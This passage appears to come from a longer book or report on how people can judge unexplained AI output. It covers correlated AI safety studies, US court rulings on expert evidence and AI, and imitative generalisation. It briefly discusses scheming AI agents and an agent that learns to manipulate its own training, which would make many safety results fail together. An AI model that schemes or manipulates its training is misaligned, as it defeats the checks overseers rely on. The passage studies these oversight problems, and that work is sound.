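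Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the chance of scheming was 50 per cent before anyone read the papers. A study of a safe agent is always reassuring, and a study of a scheming agent is reassuring half the time. If the papers are independent, a scheming agent has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing ten reassuring results, so ten such results lower the probability of scheming to about 0.1 per cent. But if there is also a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case every study would be reassuring whatever the agent was like, the probability of scheming is about 9 per cent. A hundred more reassuring papers based on the same theory would still leave it at about 9 per cent.

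A careful reader could spot an assumption that all ten papers state, but Bowkis and colleagues worry more about connections that nobody notices. AI agents that share weights or training data may share blind spots, and agents trained against the same reward model inherit its biases. The people who review their work also share biases. AI agents can also produce far more papers than people can, which makes such connections easier to miss.

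Comparing the papers two at a time may not reveal that they tend to be wrong together. For example, three methods could each be wrong half the time, with the first two erring independently and the third wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. Knowing that one method is wrong doesn't help predict whether either of the others is, so every correlation between pairs is zero, and the formula for the effective number of judges gives three. But all three are wrong together a quarter of the time, twice as often as three independent methods would be.

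The connections between results can also change. Many safety results might hold only while an AI agent can't manipulate its own training. If a new agent learns to manipulate it, all of those results fail at once, even ones that looked unrelated in every earlier agent.

Debate and amplification don't yet solve this. When the parts of an argument are probabilities rather than logical steps, the judge also needs to know how the parts depend on one another, which may be harder to assess than any single part. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from engineers who write safety cases, some of whom draw maps of how pieces of evidence are related. But these maps can include only the connections that someone has thought of.

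An overseer could reduce the problem by relying on fewer papers, but if an AI agent picks them, she has to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues propose having an agent carry out a few new studies designed to capture the findings of the whole collection. A separate agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the originals, and its success would measure how much the new studies had preserved. People could then check a handful of studies properly instead of skimming hundreds. But a high score would show only that the new studies agree with the old ones. If the old ones all rest on a false theory, the new ones could score perfectly by resting on it too.

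## How courts treat experience-based experts and unexplained AI output

Courts have faced a version of the official's problem for much longer than AI developers have. Lawyers call expert witnesses on tyres, fingerprints or disease, and some of these experts can't fully explain how they reach their conclusions. In an American federal court, the judge, who usually has no training in the expert's field, decides whether the opinion is reliable enough for the jury to hear. She doesn't have to decide whether it is right.

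### What a judge checks

For most of the twentieth century, many American courts asked only whether specialists generally accepted the expert's method. The test came from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a court refused to hear the results of an early lie detector based on blood pressure. A non-expert can apply this test fairly easily, because she only has to find out what specialists think. But the test excludes good methods that are new and admits bad ones that their practitioners believe in.

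The Supreme Court replaced the general acceptance test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families had sued the maker of Bendectin, a morning sickness drug, over their sons' serious birth defects. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies, covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused malformations. The families' eight experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical similarity to other substances and their own reanalysis of published data. The lower courts refused to hear them because specialists didn't generally accept that kind of evidence. The Supreme Court sent the case back, ruling that judges must assess for themselves whether an expert's method is valid and fits the case, rather than rely on general acceptance.

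The Court suggested some questions for her to ask:

- Can anyone test the method, and has anyone done so?
- Have other scientists reviewed it, and has a journal published it?
- How often does it give wrong answers, and do any standards control how people use it?
- How widely do specialists accept it?

The Court called the list flexible and told judges to look at an expert's methods, not the conclusions. Chief Justice Rehnquist agreed that the old test had gone, but he objected that judges would now have to become "amateur scientists". (When the Bendectin case returned to the appeals court, the judges there applied the new test and excluded the families' experts again.)

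None of these questions requires anyone to explain an individual conclusion. The vendor of the pipe system could use blind test results to answer the questions about testing and error rates, even if nobody knows why Mill Street is on the list. The vendor would do worse on peer review if it kept its methods secret.

A later case seems less favourable to unexplained claims. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer had smoked, but he had also handled transformer fluid contaminated with PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. His experts said the PCBs had contributed to his cancer. They cited four studies of factory workers, and experiments in which infant mice developed tumours after researchers injected them with huge doses of PCBs. But the mice had a different kind of cancer, and the studies of workers didn't support the experts' opinion either. One was about people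 who had worked with mineral oil and never mentioned PCBs.

The Supreme Court ruled that a judge doesn't have to admit an opinion "connected to existing data only by the *ipse dixit* of the expert", meaning the expert's bare word. The judge may decide that the gap between the data and the opinion is too great.

The pipe system's list has such a gap, since it goes from decades of records to a block number with no reasoning in between. But a good blind test can make up for the missing reasoning by showing how often the system's predictions are right. Joiner's experts had no comparable record of correctly identifying which cancers PCBs had caused, so the judge would have had only their word for it.

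### A tyre examiner and a perfume tester

Neither case settled what to do about experts who rely mainly on experience. The Supreme Court took up that question in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999). A rear tyre on Patrick Carmichael's minivan had blown out, and the van overturned, killing one passenger and badly injuring others. The family sued the tyre's maker and distributor. Their expert, Dennis Carlson, an engineer who had worked for Michelin for ten years, concluded that the tyre was defective.

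The tread had separated from the rest of the tyre. Carlson believed that if a puncture hadn't caused this, either the tyre was defective or somebody had driven on it with too little air or too much weight. He said this misuse leaves four signs: more wear on the tyre's shoulders than in the centre, a groove where the tyre's edge has pressed against the wheel, discoloured sidewalls, and marks on the wheel's rim. If he found fewer than two, he blamed a defect.

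The tyre was about five years old and bald in places, with two badly repaired punctures. Carlson admitted that the tyre showed all four signs of misuse to some degree, but he discounted them as too faint or in the wrong pattern. For example, one shoulder was more worn than the centre, but he expected misuse to wear down both shoulders.

His method looked like a stepwise argument, and anyone could follow the rule about two signs out of four. But the answer depended on whether each sign was strong enough to count, and he claimed a tacit skill for judging that by looking at the tyre and feeling it. The trial judge excluded his opinion, but the appeals court reversed that decision because it thought *Daubert* applied to scientific testimony and not to skill based on experience.

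The Supreme Court disagreed and restored the exclusion. It ruled that a judge must check every kind of expert and may use whichever of the *Daubert* questions are helpful. The Court accepted that Carlson was qualified and that engineers can learn things by examining tyres, but the issue was whether he could reliably tell why this particular tyre had failed.

The justices' main reason for doubting Carlson's method required no knowledge of tyres. He claimed he could interpret slight differences in wear, but when lawyers asked how far the tyre had travelled, he couldn't say whether it was more than 10,000 miles or more than 50,000. It was reasonable to wonder how an inspection could be precise enough to interpret the wear but not to estimate the mileage. There was also no sign that other experts used his rule or distinguished, as he did, between wear on one shoulder and wear on both, and no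 article supported his approach.

This is a good example of questioning a pattern-based claim from the outside. The official could similarly ask the pipe system questions whose answers she can look up, such as which of two streets has had more leaks. If it gets these wrong, she has reason to doubt its finer judgements. But this check is only suggestive, because a person can be good at one task and bad at a related one. A better check would have been to give Carlson tyres that a laboratory had run until they failed, some sound but overloaded and others with known defects, and count how often he identified the cause. The Court said that a judge may ask how often an engineer's experience-based method has produced wrong results, but nobody had an answer for Carlson's method.

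The Court's example of an expert relying purely on experience was a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odours at a sniff. The Court suggested asking whether others in his field would recognise his preparation as acceptable. This seems a weak question, since a judge could easily test the skill by having someone hand the tester unlabelled bottles. Colleagues' approval also means little if the whole field is unreliable, as the Court noted elsewhere in the opinion, using astrology as an example.

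### What an experienced witness has to explain

In 2000 the judiciary rewrote Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert witnesses, to reflect these three cases. Under the official note to the rule, experience alone can qualify an expert, but a witness who relies mainly on experience must explain how it leads to the conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis for the opinion, and how she applied it reliably to the facts.

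Requiring experts to explain their judgements is wrong for some tacit skills. The nurses who recognised infections in newborn babies couldn't at first say how they did it, so a judge who insisted on an explanation might have excluded them and admitted a less accurate colleague who could talk fluently about symptoms. An explanation also might not describe how the expert actually reached the judgement. The requirement makes more sense if the witness is allowed to meet it with a record, such as how many babies she flagged and how many of those were infected.

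Many judges also weren't checking reliability themselves. *Daubert* had made this the judge's job, and the judge should admit the testimony only if it more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. But *Conference on Proposed Amendments* (2019) records lawyers' and judges' worries that courts were leaving doubts about a method for juries to weigh. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to these rules, gives this as the reason for a 2023 amendment. The rule now states explicitly that the party calling the expert must show the judge that the opinion more likely than not meets each requirement.

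The note to the 2023 amendment also advises judges to get an estimate of a forensic method's error rate where possible. It warns experts in fields that rely on subjective judgement not to claim absolute certainty.

### A witness that can't be asked

A detection dog can't explain its alerts. It sniffs a car and sits down, and a police officer decides whether to search. American courts have had to work out what evidence about the dog justifies acting on an alert.

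*Florida v. Harris* (2013) began when an officer stopped Clayton Harris's truck for an expired licence plate. Harris was visibly nervous, and the officer walked a drug-detection dog called Aldo around the truck. Aldo alerted to drugs at the driver's door handle. The officer found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but found 200 loose pseudoephedrine pills and other ingredients for making methamphetamine. Some weeks later, while Harris was out on bail, the officer stopped him again. Aldo alerted at the same door handle, but the search found nothing of interest. The officer thought Harris had probably left a trace of methamphetamine on the handle.

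Florida's highest court ruled that Aldo's training and certification weren't enough. The state also had to produce the dog's field records, including how often he had alerted when there were no drugs. The officer had kept records only of alerts that led to arrests.

The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed it. The justices said that field records can mislead in both directions. If a dog misses the drugs in a car, the officer usually doesn't search it and never learns of the mistake. If the dog alerts and the officer finds nothing, the dog may still have smelled drugs that were well hidden or had been there earlier. In a controlled test, somebody knows where the drugs are. The Court ruled that an officer can generally rely on a dog that has performed well in such a test or earned certification from a genuine organisation. A defendant can still argue that the test was too easy or that the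 handler gave the dog cues.

The Court was right that the records were a poor measure of Aldo's error rate, because some errors could never be observed, just as a city never learns whether the mains it replaced would have burst. But how often a dog's alerts are right also depends on how many of the cars it sniffs contain drugs. Suppose a dog alerts to 90 per cent of cars that contain drugs and 10 per cent of those that don't. If half of the cars in its certification test contain drugs, 90 per cent of its alerts will be right. If only one car in twenty on the road contains drugs, 32 per cent will be. An officer can't tell from a certificate which figure applies. A base rate for cars in general would also understate the chance that a driver who couldn't stop shaking had drugs in the car.

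Police need only enough suspicion to justify a search, a lower standard than courts apply to expert testimony. The ruling is therefore not a precedent for letting a jury convict someone on the basis of a dog's alert.

Certification also means little if the handler knows where the drugs are. In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (2011), Lisa Lit and colleagues tested the handler's influence by having 18 dog-handler teams search four rooms of a church twice each, for 144 searches in all. They told the handlers that each room might contain up to three target scents and that red paper would mark a scent's location in some rooms. No room contained drugs or explosives, but the researchers had hidden sausages and tennis balls in two of them to distract the dogs.

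Handlers reported 225 alerts when the correct number was zero, and only 21 of the 144 searches had none. Alerts were more common at the red paper than at the hidden sausages, so the handlers' beliefs affected the results more than the dogs' interest in the sausages did.

Lit and colleagues couldn't tell whether the dogs had responded to unintended cues or the handlers had reported alerts that never happened. The experiment also doesn't measure how often false alerts occur in ordinary searches, because officers don't usually have a researcher telling them where the drugs are. It does show that a dog's certification test should be blind, which the Supreme Court didn't require.

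Language models, too, can take cues from their users, as the experiments with planted hints showed. If the official asks a chatbot whether the old main under Mill Street is about to burst, a yes may partly reflect how she worded the question.

### A rule for output that no expert presents

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, which leaves a gap when AI output is presented without one. Suppose the main under Mill Street bursts, and a shopkeeper sues the city for ignoring the warning. An engineer who relied on the AI system when testifying that the main was failing would have to show that her reliance was justified. But the shopkeeper might call a clerk who printed the January list and knows nothing about how the system works. The clerk offers no opinion of her own, so it isn't clear that anyone has to show that the list is reliable.

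In November 2024 Judge Richard Sullivan, a member of the Advisory Committee, told his colleagues that there may be no witness who can explain how a machine learns, according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*. He thought the usual *Daubert* analysis wouldn't work on such a machine, but that the lack of a witness didn't make it unreliable.

The committee drafted a new Rule 707 to fill the gap. As Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025) reports, its parent body voted in June 2025 to publish the draft for comment, with only the Department of Justice opposed. The committee then revised the draft substantially in May 2026:

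| | August 2025 draft | May 2026 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Machine-generated evidence", except from simple scientific instruments | Products of artificial intelligence, except facts that a court can accept without proof |
| Standard | Refers to the requirements of Rule 702 | Writes out the same requirements in full |
| Expert | Not required | Ordinarily required to show reliability, but other proof may do in exceptional circumstances |
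| Warning to the other side | Not in the text | Reasonable notice |
| Definition of AI | None | A machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set |

Both drafts require the evidence to help the jury, rest on sufficient data and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. They apply only when no expert witness presents the output and it would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. Both would probably cover the printed list from Mill Street.

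The change of name addresses a common complaint that "machine-generated" could cover a fax or a copy of a phone's contents. The exception for facts that need no proof is meant for things like distances on Google Maps, which courts already accept.

The committee's note to the redraft lists what a judge would usually consider. She would ask whether the training data represent the people or things in the case, and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. She would also ask whether someone can reproduce or audit the output, whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system, and whether the other side has access to it and enough information about how it works. For the Mill Street list, she might ask how many of the training records covered old cast iron and whether anyone but the vendor had run a blind test. A non-expert can ask these questions, though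 she may need help with the answers.

For systems that nobody can explain, the committee advises judges to find, in most cases, that the party offering the output hasn't shown the method to be reliable. It compares such a system to a witness who relies on experience, and quotes the passage from 2000 about explaining how experience leads to a conclusion. But the party can overcome the problem by showing through an expert how the system was trained and establishing, for instance with validation studies, that its error rate is low.

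This combination is less contradictory than it may look, because an expert who cannot say why the system listed Mill Street may still be able to describe the records it learned from, the test it passed and how closely the tested mains resemble this one. The committee would let the party explain why the system is usually right instead of explaining its conclusion. The official can make the same stepwise argument for trusting a pattern-based claim.

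The advice has some weak points. Results are often unexplainable because training has combined many weak cues in a way that no one can put into words, but the committee attributes them to a machine that "has developed the ability to program itself", which suggests something exotic. The note also doesn't define a low error rate. A judge who hears that the system wrongly flags few sound mains might not realise that most of its alarms could still be false, because bursts are rare.

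It is also unclear what happens if the validation studies are excellent but no expert presents them. The text of the redraft would let a judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances, and one part of the note gives convincing validation tests as an example. But the part about unexplainable systems mentions an expert, which an earlier version of the note did not do at that point (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2025).

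### Whether an expert must appear

This question divided people more than any other part of the proposal. The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Some critics feared that a rule meant to keep out unreliable AI evidence would give lawyers a recognised way to offer it without an expert. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the rule's text would probably encourage unreliable evidence.

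The committee considered three versions in May. One would have required an expert to convince the judge that the system is reliable. Another would have also required an expert at the trial, so the other side could cross-examine someone. Members preferred the version in the table, which normally requires an expert for the judge but allows other proof. Supporters of this flexibility had argued that unbiased tests can show reliability by themselves, and that a strict requirement might become outdated as AI systems improve.

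Cross-examination is less useful with unexplained AI output than with an ordinary expert. A lawyer could ask Carlson why he had discounted the wear on one shoulder, and his answers did a lot to discredit him. An engineer presenting the Mill Street list can't answer the equivalent question about the system, but she can say how many of the tested mains were cast iron, who chose them and whether the vendor has updated the software since. A printed study covers only the questions its authors thought of, so it seems sensible to want an expert in most cases, at least while few judges have seen such studies.

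Others disputed whether courts need a rule at all. The Department of Justice told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that AI evidence without an expert was a problem that had not yet arisen, and that judges could already deal with it. The committee reported that a witness at a January 2026 hearing made a similar point, having found no case in which a party offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. The witness also recommended that any rule set standards designed for machines instead of borrowing those for human experts.

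Federal public defenders replied that such evidence was already appearing in their cases. Nicole Owens, who spoke for them in May, accepted that software that merely copies a phone's data may not need an expert. She was concerned about feeding the copy into an AI tool that looks for patterns or infers relationships between people, which an expert would normally do. Andrea Roth, a law professor who has advised the committee on the rule, noted that a judge could currently admit an AI tool's conclusions through an ordinary witness without checking their reliability under Rule 702.

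Jeffrey Bellin, another law professor, would instead fill the gap by extending the hearsay rule, with its many exceptions, to statements by AI systems. Courts use that rule to restrict second-hand statements, largely because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made them. In an abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), he points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If a neighbour had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would generally keep it out.

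The committee considers the hearsay rule a poor fit, because its remedy is to bring the speaker to court for questioning, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin's proposal would at least stop the clerk from simply handing over the list. It is less clear how well hearsay exceptions designed for human statements would separate accurate systems from inaccurate ones. For example, the exception for things people say in the excitement of a startling event, which assumes they haven't had time to make anything up, has no obvious equivalent for a list of water mains.

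The committee didn't send the redraft out for further comment in May because it planned to hear from technical experts and lawyers first, at a meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, that symposium was meant to decide whether the country needs Rule 707 and a companion rule on deepfakes and, if so, how to word them. By early November, the project was in doubt. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports worries about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI, and describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the effort.

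Rule 707 therefore remains a draft. As of May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version more than three years from taking effect, which would mean December 2029 at the earliest. Until then, Rule 702 still covers experts who rely on AI, and judges have to deal with clerks and printouts as best they can.

### How well judges understand the evidence

All of this assumes that judges can tell a good validation study from a bad one. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 American state trial judges about the *Daubert* factors in a study published in 2001. Most of the judges supported their role as gatekeepers, and most said that error rates were useful for deciding whether to admit evidence. But when asked what an error rate was and how they would use one, only 4 per cent showed a clear understanding. Only 6 per cent showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the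 idea that a scientific claim must be open to disproof. The judges did much better on peer review, at 71 per cent, and general acceptance, at 82 per cent.

These results suggest that judges may fall back on what other specialists think, much as they did before 1993. But the survey is old, and it covered state judges, some of whom worked under the older test. The judges also answered without preparation, whereas in a real case they would have written arguments from both sides and time to read them.

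In a test closer to a real ruling, Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff (2000) described a psychologist's proposed testimony in a hostile workplace case to 144 Florida judges and asked whether they would admit it. Some judges read about a well-designed study, while others read about one with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. Neither the flaws nor publication in a peer-reviewed journal made much difference to whether judges would admit the testimony. This is more worrying than failing to define a term, although these judges, too, had no opposing lawyer to point out the flaw.

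Judges changed their behaviour after *Daubert*. Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill of the research organisation RAND examined 399 federal opinions in civil cases from 1980 to 1999, and reported in 2002 that judges had begun to examine reliability more closely and to exclude more of the challenged evidence. This shows that judges took the role seriously, but establishing whether they excluded the right experts would require knowing which experts were correct.

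### Fingerprints and the benefit of the doubt

The record in criminal cases is worse. American courts began accepting fingerprint evidence in 1911, a century before the first large test of examiners' accuracy. They also admitted bite marks, hair comparisons and other methods that PCAST and earlier reviewers found poorly validated.

In January 2002 Louis Pollak, a federal judge in Philadelphia, ruled that FBI examiners could show a jury the similarities between two fingerprints but couldn't say that they came from the same person. He found that the method was generally accepted but that nobody had properly tested it. Two months later, after hearing more evidence, he reversed the ruling.

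At the second hearing, the FBI reported that its examiners made very few mistakes on its internal tests. A British fingerprint expert testified that the tests were far too easy. Pollak largely agreed, but he admitted the examiners' testimony, partly because he saw no evidence that their error rate was unacceptably high. An easy test is unlikely to produce such evidence even if the true rate is high. The FBI's mistaken identification after the Madrid bombings came two years later.

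Pollak in effect gave an established method the benefit of the doubt. The party that offers an expert is supposed to show that the method is reliable, so weak tests should have counted against the FBI. But excluding fingerprint identifications would have disrupted thousands of cases, and almost every other court had admitted them. An overseer may feel the same pressure to accept an AI system that her organisation has used for years. Insisting on a validation study is much easier before anyone depends on the system.

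Courts also seem to have been stricter with some parties' experts than with others'. The legal scholar Michael Risinger reviewed reported federal appeals after *Daubert* and found 67 in which criminal defendants challenged the prosecution's experts. The prosecution won all but six. In civil cases, defendants who challenged plaintiffs' experts won nearly two thirds of the time. Criminal and civil experts differ, and reported appeals are a selective sample, so the gap doesn't prove bias. But it would be surprising if prosecutors' experts were so much more reliable than other experts, given what later tests found.

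Defendants often lack the means to challenge expert testimony well. Brandon Garrett and Peter Neufeld (2009) read the trial transcripts of 137 people who were convicted after forensic testimony from the prosecution and whom DNA tests later showed to be innocent. In 82 of the trials, a prosecution analyst drew conclusions that the data didn't support. Defence lawyers rarely questioned the analysts about these mistakes and rarely had experts of their own. Because the study covered only wrongful convictions, bad testimony is probably less common in trials generally. Most of the trials also took place before *Daubert* or in courts that it didn't bind.

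Some courts have done better. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court ruled 4–3 that a firearms examiner should not have told a jury, without qualification, that bullets came from a particular gun. The majority examined the black-box studies in detail, including the dispute over how to score inconclusive answers, and would have let the examiner say that the marks were consistent with that gun. The four judges had no scientific training, but they worked out what the studies did and didn't support with help from experts who criticised the studies.

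Judges can also appoint neutral experts. When thousands of women sued the makers of silicone breast implants, Judge Sam Pointer appointed a panel of four scientists to review the evidence. In 1998 the panel reported that the evidence didn't show that the implants caused the immune system and connective tissue diseases many of the women blamed on them. Judges rarely appoint such experts, partly because the process is slow and expensive and partly because the experts' view may in practice decide the case.

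### What courts have and what they leave undone

Unlike the official at the public works office, the Maryland judges heard from an opponent with a strong reason to find mistakes. Abruquah's lawyers had a client facing decades in prison, and they could demand documents, question the examiner under oath and call critics as witnesses. When the vendor presents its blind test to the city, everyone in the room may want the purchase to go ahead. The city could pay an outside engineer to argue against the system, preferably with a bonus for each error she proves. It could also require the vendor to give her the test records and access to the software, which the committee's draft note would have judges consider.

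Courts and debate between AI systems both rely on an opponent to find errors. Debate fails when an AI gives a prediction without an explanation, because the opponent has no step to attack. Courts largely avoid this problem by having lawyers argue about the expert's method, tests and record, where there is usually plenty to check.

A judge must also give her decision in public, often with written reasons, and a higher court can review it. Later judges can learn from her reasoning, but they can also copy her mistakes, as when courts admitted forensic methods mainly because other courts had done so.

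A judge can also refuse more easily than the official can. If a judge excludes an expert, the party that needed the testimony may lose, and the law accepts this because that party had to prove its case. The official can't rely on a similar rule, because the main may still burst if she refuses to act on the list on the grounds that the vendor hasn't shown it is reliable. She has to compare the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing, which a judge ruling on admissibility doesn't have to do.

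Admitting an opinion also does not mean that the judge believes it. Suppose the vendor proves that 15 per cent of the mains it flags will burst within the year. A judge could reasonably find the system reliable and let a jury hear that the Mill Street main has a 15 per cent chance of bursting. A jury asked whether the main was more likely than not to burst should say no, and the official would still have to decide whether that risk is enough to close a shopping street.

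Courts deal with one dispute at a time and may spend months on a single expert. An AI system can produce thousands of claims a day, so an overseer can't hold a hearing for each. She could hold one for the whole system and then check a random sample of its output. Courts have little experience with the second step. If a judge admits a type of software and the developer later updates it, nobody at the court monitors whether the error rate has changed, so a future defendant has to raise the matter.

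Judges also rarely find out whether they were right. A civil case usually ends without independent proof of what caused a cancer or a crash, and most convictions leave no DNA that could be tested years later. Kahneman and Klein would not expect anyone to develop good intuitions about experts under those conditions. The official is better off, because by next January she will know which of the mains she left in the ground have burst.

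## Putting the AI's pattern into a form people can judge

The official could learn more before January if someone turned the patterns the system has learned about pipes into a guide she could read and judge. For example, she would doubt a rule that mains burst more often when the records give their diameter in inches, even though a blind test on the same city's records might support it.

In 2020 Christiano proposed a method, now usually called imitative generalisation, to search for such guides. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, sets out the steps but calls the method more of a research proposal than an algorithm. The guide could fill a library, provided that people can use it to make predictions, whereas Rudin would have the city fit a rule short enough to understand at a glance.

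### Searching for instructions

Call a candidate guide *z*. A good guide should seem plausible to people before they look at the data. It should also let people who assume it is true predict the cases whose outcomes they already have. The method looks for the *z* that maximises

log prior(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*)

Here *x* is a past case, such as a main and its records, and *y* is what happened to it. P(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability a person gives to that outcome when she sees the records and assumes the guide *z* is true. The sum runs over all the past cases. This is Bayes's rule, which multiplies how believable the guide is by how well it fits the past cases, with a person judging both.

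Comparing 1,000 guides on 10,000 mains would take ten million judgements, more than people could make themselves. Developers would therefore collect a sample of judgements and train one model to predict how plausible people would find a guide, and another to predict the probability they would give an outcome. Most people can't put a number on a guide's plausibility, so Barnes suggests asking them which of two guides is more plausible. As the search reaches new kinds of guide, the developers would collect new judgements and retrain both models.

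People then apply the winning guide to new cases. The official might work through 500 of this year's mains, chosen at random, and a final model would learn to predict what she would say about the other 9,500. It only has to handle mains like the 500 it learned from. The official herself makes the risky step from past mains to this year's, using the guide, whereas an ordinary AI system makes that step in whatever way its training happened to produce.

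In Barnes's example, people know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart. They have one set of photographs labelled by breed and another without labels. Every husky in the labelled set is standing on snow, but some in the unlabelled set are on grass. One possible guide describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that resembles a wolf. Another says that a picture shows a husky if its bottom half is mostly white.

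Suppose the labelled set has 50 huskies, and people using either guide would give the correct label a 90 per cent chance for each. Suppose also that the guides do equally well on the other breeds. People find the description of the dog much more plausible and give it a prior of 0.01, compared with 0.0001 for the snow rule. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

| | Dog rule | Snow rule |
|---|---|---|
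| Log of the prior | −4.6 | −9.2 |
| Fit to the 50 huskies | −5.3 | −5.3 |
| Total | −9.9 | −14.5 |

The difference of 4.6 is the natural logarithm of 100, so the dog rule is favoured 100 to 1. People who follow it will also recognise a husky on grass. Training a neural network directly on the photographs would not particularly favour the dog over the snow, so the network might have got pictures of huskies on grass wrong.

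In imitative generalisation, people make the predictions from the guide, so a guide that merely sounds good will score badly on the past cases. Rewarding a system for accurate predictions and for explanations that sound right would be simpler, but the explanations would not have to reflect how the system made its predictions. The reasons that models give for their answers have the same problem.

People's sense of what is plausible only decides between rules that fit the data almost equally well. If the snow rule fitted slightly better, so that people using it gave each husky a 95 per cent chance instead of 90, it would overtake the dog rule after 86 photographs. This is useful when the odd-looking rule is true. In Syracuse, a rule based on the year of installation would seem arbitrary to anyone who hadn't thought of the different vendors. Such a rule could still win with enough bursts in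 the records, but so could the rule about inches, if it fitted them well enough.

The formula also selects only one guide. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a detailed review of the proposal, points out that Christiano wanted a range of beliefs, weighted by probability, but it is hard to see how the published descriptions would produce one. The difference could matter for the new plastic under Canal Street. Suppose a guide that gives the main a 1 per cent chance of bursting is 60 per cent likely to be right, and one that gives it a 10 per cent chance is 40 per cent likely to be right. The formula would select the first guide, with its estimate of 1 per cent, but the weighted average of the two is 4.6 per cent.

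### Skills that words don't carry

Developers may not be able to find a good guide even if one exists. They train neural networks by making many small adjustments and can calculate which ones will help, but they have no such calculation for editing a guide's sentences. Barnes suggests that people could write candidate guides and a model could learn to produce more like them.

Some skills may also be impossible to write down at a reasonable length. Barnes thinks explaining how to recognise dog breeds is probably much harder than showing somebody examples, and that people who look for features on a list may do worse than people who just recognise the dog. Diagrams could help with dogs, because people are good at seeing. It is much less clear what would help someone follow instructions on how proteins fold.

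Barnes's alternative to text is a neural network with notes on what its parts do. One part might be labelled as responding to dogs' ears, and another as giving the final answer on whether the dog is a husky. People would run the network on a new photograph and read off the results, without having to understand how it detects an ear. Barnes compares this to helping a blind person label pictures. Written instructions would have to explain how to find edges pixel by pixel, but a set of labelled detectors for ears, tails and fluffy coats would make the job manageable.

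The notes might be wrong. If someone labelled a snow detector as a husky detector, the network would do just as well on the training photographs. The proposal relies on people noticing when the parts, as described, don't make sense together. If the "husky" verdict depended entirely on a part that responds to white ground, and not at all on the ears or tail, people would find that implausible and give the notes a low prior. This works for dogs because everyone knows roughly which features identify a dog. The official doesn't know what a network that predicts bursts should look like inside, and an engineer may not know either.

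### Guides too long to read

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that people are bad at judging how likely even simple statements are, and that this is largely why we need science. He also had no idea, even in theory, how to assign a prior to a guide containing many big claims that depend on one another.

One reply was that people have nothing better to use than their best judgement, with help from AI assistants. If they decided that a network's assumptions were better than their own, they could adopt those. Another was that science improves our beliefs mostly by collecting data, though scientists still have to prefer some of the many theories that fit the data. A third was that people needn't produce a number, because they can judge whether a change makes the guide more or less plausible. These replies answer the first half of Ngo's objection reasonably well, but the respondent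 admitted being unsure how big an obstacle the second half was.

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues addressed the second half in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), which *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains at length. The guide may be far too long for anyone to read. That isn't a serious problem for a single prediction, because an AI assistant or a pair of debaters can quote the few passages that matter, but the prior is a judgement about the whole guide.

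Suppose a guide contains 1,000 statements and people think each is 99 per cent likely to be true. If the statements are independent, the chance that they are all true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent. If they must be either all true or all false, the chance is 99 per cent. These figures differ by a factor of about 23,000, which is much larger than the 100 to 1 advantage of the dog rule. People need to know how the statements depend on one another to tell where the guide falls between these figures, but they can only think about a few statements at a time.

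Irving shows why people may not be able to save work by sorting the statements into groups, judging each group separately and multiplying the results. A model that writes the guide could produce the statement that a husky is a large, fluffy dog, then the same statement with "big" instead of "large", and so on through many small changes until it reaches the statement that ripe tomatoes are usually red. Each statement is closely related to its neighbours, but the first has nothing to do with the last, so there is no natural place to divide them into groups.

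Another idea is to calculate the probability of the whole guide from people's judgements about pairs of its statements. This can fail for the same reason that comparing safety papers in pairs can miss the errors they share. *Notes on Learning the Prior* gives an example with a four-sided die. The statements "the roll is 1 or 2", "the roll is 1 or 3" and "the roll is 1 or 4" are all true when the die shows 1. If the third is changed to "the roll is 2 or 3", the three can never all be true, but any two are still both true a quarter of the time. Someone who saw only the pairs couldn't tell a guide that might be right from one that contradicts itself.

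Irving and colleagues leave open the possibility that people might use a rule like this with a safety margin for the cases where it goes wrong, but people would first have to know what those cases look like. In a comment on the *Notes*, Irving wrote that if some of what a model has learned is statistical, it is hard to see how anyone could convey it to people without some simplifying assumption.

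By then Christiano had also become less hopeful about a giant text and expected *z* would have to reflect the structure of the neural network itself. Finding a guide would then mean understanding what a trained network has learned.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess is a good place to try this, because programs have played better than people for decades and anyone can find out which moves work. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero used and people didn't. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

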